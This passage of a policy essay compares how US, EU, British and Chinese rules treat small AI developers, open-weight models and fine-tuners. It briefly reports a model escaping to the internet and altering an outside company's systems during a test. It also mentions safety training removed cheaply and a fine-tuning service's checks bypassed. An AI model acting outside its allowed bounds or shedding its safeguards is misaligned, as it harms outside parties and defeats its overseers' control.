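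MacCarthy objects that how a company releases a model has little to do with how the model behaves. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that version to face less scrutiny. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

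The exclusion helps startups that publish their weights, but it also helps Meta and the largest Chinese developers. It doesn't help small companies that keep their models closed.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress is considering three proposals for binding rules: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have experts evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, an earlier draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, from June 2026, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years.

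Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act was introduced in July. The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as the states, 10²⁶ FLOP, but sorts developers by money differently:

| Category | Revenue over the past 36 months | Spending on AI development over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than 50 million dollars | At least 1 billion dollars | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
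| Very large frontier developer | More than 5 billion dollars | At least 10 billion dollars | All of the above; have a licensed body assess whether its precautions are adequate |

A developer must meet both tests to be in a category. A startup with little revenue but a billion dollars to spend on training could therefore be "large" under this bill and not under the state laws. Arcee, whose entire 2025 model range cost about 20 million dollars, would be far below the threshold. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the bill to a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

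The bill is less clear about people who modify existing models. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model with enough compute to meet the threshold, which includes compute from the original training run. It omits California's wording about what the person "has used", which makes it easier to argue that a fine-tuner is a frontier developer. The duties in the table would still not apply unless the fine-tuner also passed the money tests.

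The FRONTIER Act would not ban open-weight models. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. If a company has offered a model only as an online service and then publishes the weights, this can be a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk and a new disclosure. The duty to protect weights from theft covers only unpublished ones. The bill treats any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't specify whether a hobbyist who breaks the terms of an open licence has made an unauthorised modification.

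Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill is aimed at the most advanced and most dangerous AI development, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. It would require a licence for each advanced model before release, and independent organisations would evaluate the models. If publishing weights counts as release, a developer would need a licence before uploading them.

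The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also includes a liability clause.

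According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act is aimed at "frontier labs". The announcement gives no compute or revenue threshold and does not mention published weights. The power to block a release would matter most for open-weight models, because once a model is in circulation, an emergency order to halt it could reach hosting platforms and cloud companies but not private computers. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months.

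It would be hard to place evaluators inside a developer that has no office, such as a volunteer network. A requirement with a compute threshold like the states' would not apply to these networks at the compute levels they have reached so far.

### American rules for developers of any size

Federal consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied it to small AI companies. The startup DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's, and in 2025 it finalised a settlement that required DoNotPay to pay 193,000 dollars. A company needs evidence that its chatbot is as good as a lawyer only if it makes that claim, so its advertising can determine what it has to test.

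The two-person company whose model advises patients on medicine doses would also have to deal with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software intended to guide treatment is generally a medical device. Congress exempted some software that supports doctors, provided the doctor can check the basis for its advice, but not software that advises patients directly. So the company would probably need the FDA's permission to sell its product. It could ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes at the same time, which would let it retrain the model within agreed limits without applying again for each update.

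Federal criminal law forbids making, distributing or possessing sexual images of children, including computer-generated images that viewers could not tell from photographs of a real child. In 2023 Stanford researchers found that LAION-5B, a list of billions of image links compiled by a small non-profit for training AI, included links to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. A team that downloaded the images could have possessed illegal material without knowing it, even before training a model.

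The TAKE IT DOWN Act, law since 19 May 2025 (Steptoe, 2025), makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act targets people who publish the images and sites that host them, so it does not require developers of image generators to add safeguards.

States have their own rules. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans, among other things, AI tools that promote self-harm (Mintz, 2025). It focuses mostly on the developer's intent. It also gives developers a defence if they found the problem through their own testing or substantially followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so a small company in Texas has a legal reason to adopt guidance that is otherwise voluntary.

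### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's duties for general-purpose models. The AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers, and the government has published a voluntary code on AI security. Existing regulators oversee AI products under the laws they already enforce. The dosing company would have to register its product with the medicines regulator as a medical device and, unless it was in the lowest risk class, get a certificate from an outside body. If the company misled customers, the Competition and Markets Authority could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

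The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content, whatever the size of the company. The regulator, Ofcom, has told AI companies that this includes sites where people create chatbots for others to use. The company running such a site must assess the risk of illegal content and take steps to reduce it. The maximum fine is 18 million pounds or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Small companies do not get a lower cap, as they do under the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

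Britain has gone further than the United States on AI tools for making images of child abuse. Its Crime and Policing legislation criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for this purpose, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. "Adapting" covers fine-tuning an ordinary open-weight model to produce such images, even if the person who does it never generates one.

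The offence depends on what the tool was made or adapted for, so a general image model is not covered merely because it can be misused to produce abuse images. The EU's new ban, though, is not limited to systems built to produce such images.

Testing a model for this ability creates a legal problem, because a tester who succeeds has made an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to carry out such tests. A small team without authorisation would have to rely on indirect checks, such as searching its training data for known images.

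### China

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services for people in mainland China and exclude research and internal use. They have no compute or revenue threshold. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) links the differences between Chinese, American and European rules to cultural, political and economic outlooks. The Chinese rules include political aims that the others lack.

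China requires any AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots, to pass a security assessment and be filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The provider submits information about its model, training data and own tests, and officials may test the service too. An application that directly uses a model already on file can go through a simpler registration, which is a considerable advantage for a small company that builds on another company's model without changing it.

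The tests have numerical pass marks. A technical document from 2024, since developed into a national standard, lists 31 risks, from undermining the state to discrimination and inaccurate medical information. It sets these minimum requirements:

- The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks.
- In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
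- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary questions, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

A small team could run tests of this size and would know what score it needed. European standards do not yet give the dosing company a required score. However, many of the questions concern political content, and a 90% pass mark allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. Passing shows that a service meets the government's content rules, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

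Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Depending on the type of content, the label may be a visible notice, a sound, or data in the file that identifies the provider. Platforms must look for these labels and mark content that appears to be AI-generated. Nobody may maliciously remove the labels or supply tools for doing so.

As the Interim Measures are worded, a group that only publishes weights does not run a service for the public. The company that turns those weights into a chatbot must file, even if it is much smaller than the model's developer.

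## The case for regulating only the largest developers

Some venture capitalists and startups, and many advocates of open models, want lawmakers to require safety testing, published safety frameworks and audits only from the few companies that train the most capable models. They generally accept that ordinary law applies to everyone. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that states should regulate harmful uses of AI, such as fraud and discrimination, but not impose costly administrative procedures that do little for safety.

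A new ability, such as finding software flaws without help, usually appears first in a model that was very expensive to train and reaches cheaper models some months later. Supporters of regulating only the largest developers argue that testing the most expensive models would therefore alert regulators to a danger while only a few companies can produce it, and that testing everyone else's models would add little to the warning.

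Supporters also doubt that a regulator could keep up with small developers. Hugging Face counted about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, or 73,000 a year. Even if one official could review a model in a working day, a regulator would need about 330 officials for this family of models alone. Fewer officials would be enough to give each of a dozen large laboratories its own permanent team.

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks mandatory approval would be slow even for the large companies. He predicted long queues of models waiting for tests and a disadvantage against China. Fortune's column *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) responded by quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.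 But health inspectors can cover thousands of kitchens because the rules are settled and visits are short. There is not yet an equally quick and reliable inspection for AI models, so supporters of regulating only the largest developers have a point about staffing for now.

### The open-weight letter

Supporters also value what small developers contribute. In July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter defending open development, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Arcee, Unsloth and Hugging Face are among its signatories, who numbered 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

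The signatories argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open-weight model without training their own or paying a leading laboratory's prices for every task. They say customers can keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier, while competition among many developers lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI. They also say that outsiders can find and fix flaws in models they can examine, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

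The letter does not propose a size threshold, so it supports only part of the case. It also concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its main evidence on safety is an analogy with open-source software, where public scrutiny has helped to expose flaws. The analogy works well for accidents, since anyone running a flawed web server wants the repair. But a person who downloaded a model to misuse it will keep the version that allows the misuse.

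Many signatories also have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and startups want models they can use cheaply. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both laboratories were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google had both signed by the end of that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence of what it wants from legislators.

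Anthropic didn't sign. In a separate statement, it said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed. It also welcomed industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

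Anthropic disagrees with the signatories about whether broad access favours defenders. It worries mainly about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even at the pace of the American covid vaccine programme. It wants tests to settle the question for each model.

Anthropic's position overlaps with the case for regulating only the largest developers. It would exempt startups because their models are less capable, so a startup that trained a model as capable as the leading ones would have to test it. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, sees a small company's inability to absorb the cost as a reason in itself to exempt it.

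Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, is unconvinced by Anthropic's assurances. Masnick argues that open-weight models could become the shared infrastructure of future software, as Linux did for the internet, and that American restrictions would guarantee that developers build on foreign models instead. Masnick also defends distillation as a form of learning, and it gives small teams a cheap way to build capable models.

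### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Slater (2026) proposes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that a developer's obligations should reflect what it actually knows and controls. Legislators often picture one company that builds a product, distributes it and can control what happens afterwards. Open-source developers can't control what happens after release, so they couldn't fulfil a duty to monitor users.

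Slater's main example is California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025. The law requires operating system providers to ask users for their age or birth date when they set up an account, and to pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do this easily, but many versions of Linux, the free operating system, come from volunteers or small non-profits and may have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people who had only contributed code responsible for the age check. Developers warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving Californians.

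Legislators then revised the law to cover finished operating systems and consumer applications, but not the software components inside them. It also now exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater thinks the change preserved the law's purpose, because companies with the necessary infrastructure still have to provide the age signal.

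The exemption depends on the licence, though, not the distributor's size. As worded, it could cover a large company that gives away an operating system, but it doesn't help a tiny firm that sells one. Castro argues in *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* that the EU's rules are difficult for projects built by individual contributors with no company behind them, whereas a company that develops an open model by itself can comply as readily as one with a closed model.

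Slater's principle also supports more regulation of small developers than the example suggests. Until a developer uploads the weights, it has full control and can test the model, document it or decide not to publish. Slater accepts that open projects can take such precautions and doesn't argue for a general exemption. In the California case, other companies could still provide the age check, but if a dangerous model runs on a private computer, there may be no other company able to prevent the harm.

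Slater also notes that the Linux projects got their exemption because people with legal and technical expertise noticed the problem and lobbied. Most small projects have nobody who can do that, but a size threshold protects them even if nobody lobbies for them.

### What compliance costs a small firm

The usual source for the cost of the EU's duties on high-risk AI systems is a study for the European Commission by Renda and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. They took a typical system that cost 170,000 euros to develop, estimated how many hours each duty would take and multiplied the hours by an average wage. The total was about 29,000 euros, or 17% of the development cost. Making the system accurate and robust was the largest item, at nearly 11,000 euros. A company with no quality management system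 would need another 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up and about 71,000 euros a year to maintain it.

Benjamin Mueller used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), published by the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that also published Castro's analysis. He calculated that a firm with a turnover of 10 million euros could pay up to 400,000 euros for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had misread the original study. They said that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems at companies that did none of the required work already, and that many firms had a quality management system for other reasons.

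The Commission's figures, published with its proposal for the Act, were much lower. It expected a supplier to spend 6,000 to 7,000 euros on compliance and another 3,000 to 7,500 euros on verification, and it counted human oversight separately as a cost to the system's users. Estimates for a small firm with one product therefore run from about 9,000 to 400,000 euros, depending mostly on whether the firm already has a quality management system. When it proposed the Omnibus in 2025, the Commission predicted that its extra concessions for small firms and mid-caps would save at least 225 million euros a year. All these figures are forecasts, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.

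A firm that does have to build a quality management system from nothing would pay 261,500 euros at the midpoint of the 2021 estimate, or about 52,000 a year over five years. Maintenance brings the annual cost to roughly 124,000 euros.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 500,000 euros | 25% |
| 2 million euros | 6% |
| 50 million euros | 0.25% |
| 10 billion euros | 0.001% |

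The table somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a company with ten thousand staff needs a more elaborate system than a company with four, and the Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms simplify theirs. But even if the smallest firm paid only a fifth of the standard amount, it would spend 5% of its revenue, a far larger share than the biggest company would.

Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, with few concessions for small ones. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, measured its effects by comparing companies in 61 countries according to how much their industries sold to the EU. Exposure to the law reduced profits by about 8% on average and sales by about 2%. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice the average, while the largest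 technology companies showed no significant loss.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some of this was presumably intended, since the law aimed to get rid of apps that handled data badly, but the fall in new apps is harder to dismiss.

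Customers can also shift towards large suppliers after a regulation takes effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, EU websites used 15% fewer suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones, which made the market 17% more concentrated by a standard index. This one-week change may not have lasted, since websites may have been cautious only until they understood the law.

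Together these studies are good evidence that a broad law with fixed costs hurts small firms more than large ones. They don't show that the GDPR was a mistake, because none of them compares the loss with the benefit to people's privacy. They are also less relevant to a law that requires one specific test than to a law like the GDPR, which changes how a company handles data throughout the business.

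There is less evidence on the cost of the American frontier laws. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of Illinois's law that the two companies don't expect compliance to be onerous. Compliance could still be a significant cost for a startup. If five safety specialists cost $300,000 each, hiring them would have added $1.5 million, or 7.5%, to what Arcee spent on all its 2025 models.

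Transformer also reports that a network backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed the Illinois bill. Concern for small firms can't fully explain that opposition, since the bill already exempted them.

### Does a 10²⁵ threshold cover startups?

People who agree on regulating only the largest developers still disagree about how to define them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks objected that the draft treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models and "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In November he added that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI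 Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

A rough calculation supports him on the compute line. At the chip speed and price used in the previous section, which put a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at roughly 140 million dollars, a run of 10²⁵ costs 14 million and one of 10²⁷ costs 1.4 billion. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites Stanford's AI Index for the finding that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. If that continues, the price of a run at the threshold becomes

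14 million × 0.7³ ≈ 4.8 million dollars after three years

14 million × 0.7⁵ ≈ 2.4 million dollars after five years

Costs may fall less smoothly than this, because rental prices rise when chips are scarce. The main training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. By the same method, Trinity Large's run would have cost less than 2 million dollars, a small part of what Arcee spent on its 2025 models. Still, a startup worth a billion dollars can already afford to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and within a few years many smaller startups could too.

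Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow if the law also has a revenue or spending test. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would require frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs describing the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Under both tests, a startup that earned $40 million and spent $100 million would be exempt however much compute it used.

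Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports their complaint that outside evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This competition would keep costs down for small developers if a later law covered them, but it would also make the checks less useful.

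Thresholds based on money also miss some developers. A revenue threshold alone does not cover a laboratory with rich investors and no customers, and a volunteer network may have neither revenue nor a budget. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft of June 2026 applied a revenue threshold even to ordinary "frontier developers", whom the state laws define by compute alone. The draft would have exempted a startup with little revenue from even the basic reporting duties.

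Legislators could instead raise the compute threshold as the leading models grow. This would keep startups exempt, but it would also release some capable models from regulation, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A rising threshold makes sense if models are dangerous because they are ahead of everyone else's defences, but much less sense if a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, remains dangerous however common it becomes.

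### Whether size is a good sign of danger

Critics of this view mainly argue that a developer's size is a poor guide to what its model can do. Castro calls the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold arbitrary and unconnected to any specific known risk. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Someone with a gaming computer can do this to a model that a large company spent millions to make safe.

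Supporters can reply that the person with the gaming computer only removed a refusal, and that the large company created the knowledge behind it. They can argue that regulators should therefore make the large company test the model in its unrestricted form before publishing the weights, because one test would cover thousands of later modifications. This is a good reply when the original model is above the threshold and the regulator can reach its developer, but it fails for a capable open-weight model from a company the law exempts or a country that doesn't cooperate.

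Supporters could accept a power to designate exceptional small models one by one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists this power among the ways the EU's law differs from the American bills. Designation leaves most small developers alone, but somebody has to notice the dangerous model first, and with open weights that may not happen until after they are published.

Supporters also doubt that stricter rules would reach the people who matter. Gomes argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative drives people to foreign providers, smuggled chips and private copies that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before US authorities broke it up in 2025. The case shows that people will evade export controls when the profits are large, but it is less informative about a startup that wants to sell to American hospitals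 and has every reason to comply with a testing rule.

### What would change their minds

The case for regulating only the largest developers would be weakened most if a small developer's model gave a novice substantial help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, beyond what people could already get from large developers' models. Supporters disagree about how much proof they would need. The signatories of the open-weight letter want protections to follow demonstrated harm, which could mean waiting for an attack. Anthropic would accept a dangerous result in a pre-release test as proof.

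The early-warning argument also depends on how long small developers take to catch up, because governments need time to test a leading model, understand the danger and prepare for it. Mozilla estimates a gap of four months between the best closed and open-weight models, which is already short for that purpose. If small developers matched the leaders within weeks, the argument would fail.

Cheaper testing would weaken the argument from cost. If a developer could run a reliable test for dangerous abilities in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars, meeting a requirement to run it would cost less than most startups spend on accounting. The first real figures on compliance will come from Europe after December 2027. If small firms there pay close to the Commission's 9,000 euros per product and continue to enter the market, supporters will find it hard to keep citing the GDPR. Costs near 400,000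 euros would strengthen their case considerably.

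## The case for equal duties wherever the danger is equal

A patient who takes a wrong dose of medicine is just as ill whether the advice came from a two-person company or a multinational. Supporters of equal duties would therefore base a developer's duties on the harm its model could do, not on its revenue or staff numbers. They don't want every hobbyist to do what OpenAI does. A model that only sorts holiday photographs would carry almost no duties, whoever published it.

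They also think that exempting modifiers defeats the rules on the original developer. Suppose a law makes a large company train its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons. A downstream developer can undo that training, and if the law exempts downstream developers, the regulator has nobody to act against. Williams and colleagues point out that a large company could also exploit the exemption by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data the parent may not use.

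Williams and colleagues have worked out in some detail how a law could cover modifiers. They are more cautious than the strongest supporters of equal duties, and would regulate modifiers directly only if other measures failed.

### How modification adds danger

A downstream developer can make a model more dangerous, even unintentionally, by weakening its safeguards or improving its abilities. For example, a security firm that trains a model to find flaws in its clients' software also makes a better tool for criminals. Closed models are vulnerable too. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got past the safety checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and trained GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions.

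Compute-equivalent gain measures how much a modifier can add to a model. It is the extra training compute the original developer would have needed to improve test scores by the same amount. The techniques studied include teaching a model to use a search engine, having it choose among several attempted answers, and running it inside a program that lets it work as an agent. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

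Applied to Arcee's Trinity Large, a twentyfold gain would give

20 × (1.3 × 10²⁴) = 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

On that task, the model would then perform like one above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although its training compute had barely changed. This probably overstates what a modifier can add today, because the figures come from a 2023 study and developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release. A gain on one test also may not carry over to others.

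There is much less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce", partly because news reports of misuse rarely identify the model or show whether anyone had modified it. For example, modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion have made more realistic deepfakes possible, but nobody has shown that they produced the fake pornography in the news. The case for regulating modifiers therefore depends mostly on what they have been able to do in experiments.

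### Which modifiers a law could cover

Williams and colleagues consider three policies, which a government could combine. It could regulate downstream developers directly, require upstream developers to guard against dangerous modifications, or pass no new rules and instead issue voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law applies.

Direct regulation would be justified, in their view, only for modifiers who are likely to have raised the danger to an unacceptable level, and only if duties on them would reduce it meaningfully. A law needs some way to pick these people out. Williams and colleagues compare a long list of possible criteria, including these:

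| What decides whether a modifier is covered | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The modifier's revenue or number of employees | A poor guide to danger |
| Compute used for the modification | Misses cheap removal of safeguards; a developer can stop just below the threshold |
| Fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological or nuclear materials | Hard to separate from ordinary scientific data |
| A marked improvement in the model's abilities | Nobody can measure it until the modification is finished |
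| Training compute of the original model | Takes no account of what the modifier changed |
| Whether the upstream developer allows extensive modification | Covers people who made only minor changes; encourages upstream developers to forbid modification |

The EU's one-third rule relies on the second criterion and has that weakness. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the European Commission's guidelines never clearly define "model", which leaves doubt about whether the law covers some modified models.

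A modifier's possible duties include registering with an authority, testing the modified model, replacing safeguards that the modification weakened, and reporting incidents. Williams and colleagues want these duties to be proportionate to the change. For example, a modifier might update the original developer's documentation rather than write its own from scratch.

They recommend that governments introduce all this in stages. Voluntary guidance would come first. When a government regulates upstream developers, it should also make them consider how others might modify their models. Officials would meanwhile investigate incidents to find out whether modified models were involved. If enough harm still came from modified models, a regulator could decide whom to cover by asking:

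- Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
- Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards? If so, the modifier is covered.
- Does the modifier have some other reason to think the change created an unacceptable risk? A warning from the upstream developer would count, as would a large gain in a dangerous field or heavy use of compute.

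A modifier covered by either of the last two questions would have to register the model and describe the changes and their purpose. It would also have to show that the danger remained acceptable, or that it had taken precautions such as adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment. A modifier that had removed safeguards might be exempt if the upstream developer had already shown that the model was harmless without them.

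The opening question departs significantly from equal treatment, because it would leave the same gap as EU law for people who modify capable models just below a compute threshold. Williams and colleagues accept this because they want to reinforce existing rules without extending them to new models. Applying the principle of equal danger literally would mean dropping the question and dealing with many more cases.

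### Aircraft and generic drugs

Aviation and medicine regulators have long dealt with companies that change or copy someone else's product. An American aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). US federal regulations (eCFR) require anyone who makes a major change to a design without holding its certificate to apply for a supplemental one and show that the altered aircraft meets the requirements. A small workshop that sells new wingtips, for example, must show that the whole aircraft is still safe with them fitted. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, this takes data, engineering analysis and often ground or flight tests.

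According to the FAA's *Field Approvals & Supplemental Type Certificates (STCs)*, minor changes don't need a supplemental certificate. The agency also won't combine two supplemental certificates without further proof that the combination complies. AI law could use a similar rule for models that several people have modified in turn, a case the Commission's guidelines don't address.

Generic drug makers can generally leave out the animal and human trials that the original maker had to run, according to the FDA's *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA)*, but they have to show that their product is equivalent. The central test, according to a University of North Carolina (UNC) guide also titled *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA)*, is whether the generic delivers the same amount of drug in the same amount of time. But the FDA reviews the manufacturing of generics as rigorously as that of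 new drugs and sends the same inspectors.

Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could similarly show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. The modifier could then rely on the upstream developer's tests for anything the modification hadn't affected. This would suit small teams, but it assumes that the upstream developer ran those tests, and many didn't.

Another weakness of the drug comparison is that a generic maker tries to produce the same drug, while a fine-tuner wants the model to behave differently. Fine-tuning is closer to changing an approved medicine's formula, and in Europe a company needs approval before making a major change of that kind. But AI has no accepted test, equivalent to measuring a drug in a patient's blood, for showing that two models are equally safe.

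Aircraft engineers can also usually work out what new wingtips will affect. But fine-tuning a model to write better legal letters can weaken its refusals on unrelated subjects, so the modifier may not know what to retest. A change that takes little effort isn't necessarily minor, since researchers have undermined a model's safety training with ten examples. Aviation rules also mainly prevent accidents among people who want to land safely. They would be much less useful against a buyer who wanted the aircraft to crash, and someone who removes a model's safeguards on purpose is comparable to that buyer.

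### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* applies the same principle to the decision to publish weights. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish only as openly as they can show to be safe. They don't number their tiers, but they describe four levels of access:

- **Open download.** Anyone may take the weights. Özcan and colleagues expect this to remain appropriate for most models.
- **Download for verified researchers.** This is for models that exceed a danger threshold but have clear scientific value. It resembles the way UK Biobank, a store of medical data, vets researchers and makes them protect what they receive.
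- **Use in a sandbox.** Researchers can experiment with the model in a controlled environment but never hold the weights.
- **No release.** The developer keeps the model back if no form of access is safe enough.

The second tier is fragile because one careless or dishonest researcher can move a model into the first by leaking its weights. Meta offered its original LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly about a week later. A sandbox prevents this, but it requires computers and staff. A university group that can upload a file for free may not be able to afford either.

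A model's tier would depend on what it could do in tests. AI safety institutes would choose specific threats, such as a novice trying to make a pathogen, then publish test methods and the results that count as dangerous. The developer would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for the proposed kind of release. This rule would restrict a model that failed the test even if its training compute was below the EU's threshold, and would leave a much larger model unrestricted if it passed.

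OpenAI did something like this in 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks, then released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. They object that if every developer compares its model with what is already available, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

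A fixed threshold would avoid that problem, but experts would have to agree on it. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies of Sciences looked mainly at specialised biological design tools, while RAND looked at general language models and was considerably more worried. A small developer could be free to publish under a threshold based on one report but not under one based on the other.

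### Licensing the engineer

The law professor Sharma (2025) proposes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that the duty should fall on individuals. Anyone who builds commercial AI would need a licence, as doctors do, and could lose it for careless work. An engineer would have the same obligations at a startup as at Google.

Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for covid. Reviewers examined 62 models meant to diagnose the disease or predict its course from chest scans, and found none fit for clinical use. Hospitals were already using some covid tools by then. Sharma blames basic errors in training and testing that a competent engineer should have caught, and a licensed engineer could have refused to approve the models.

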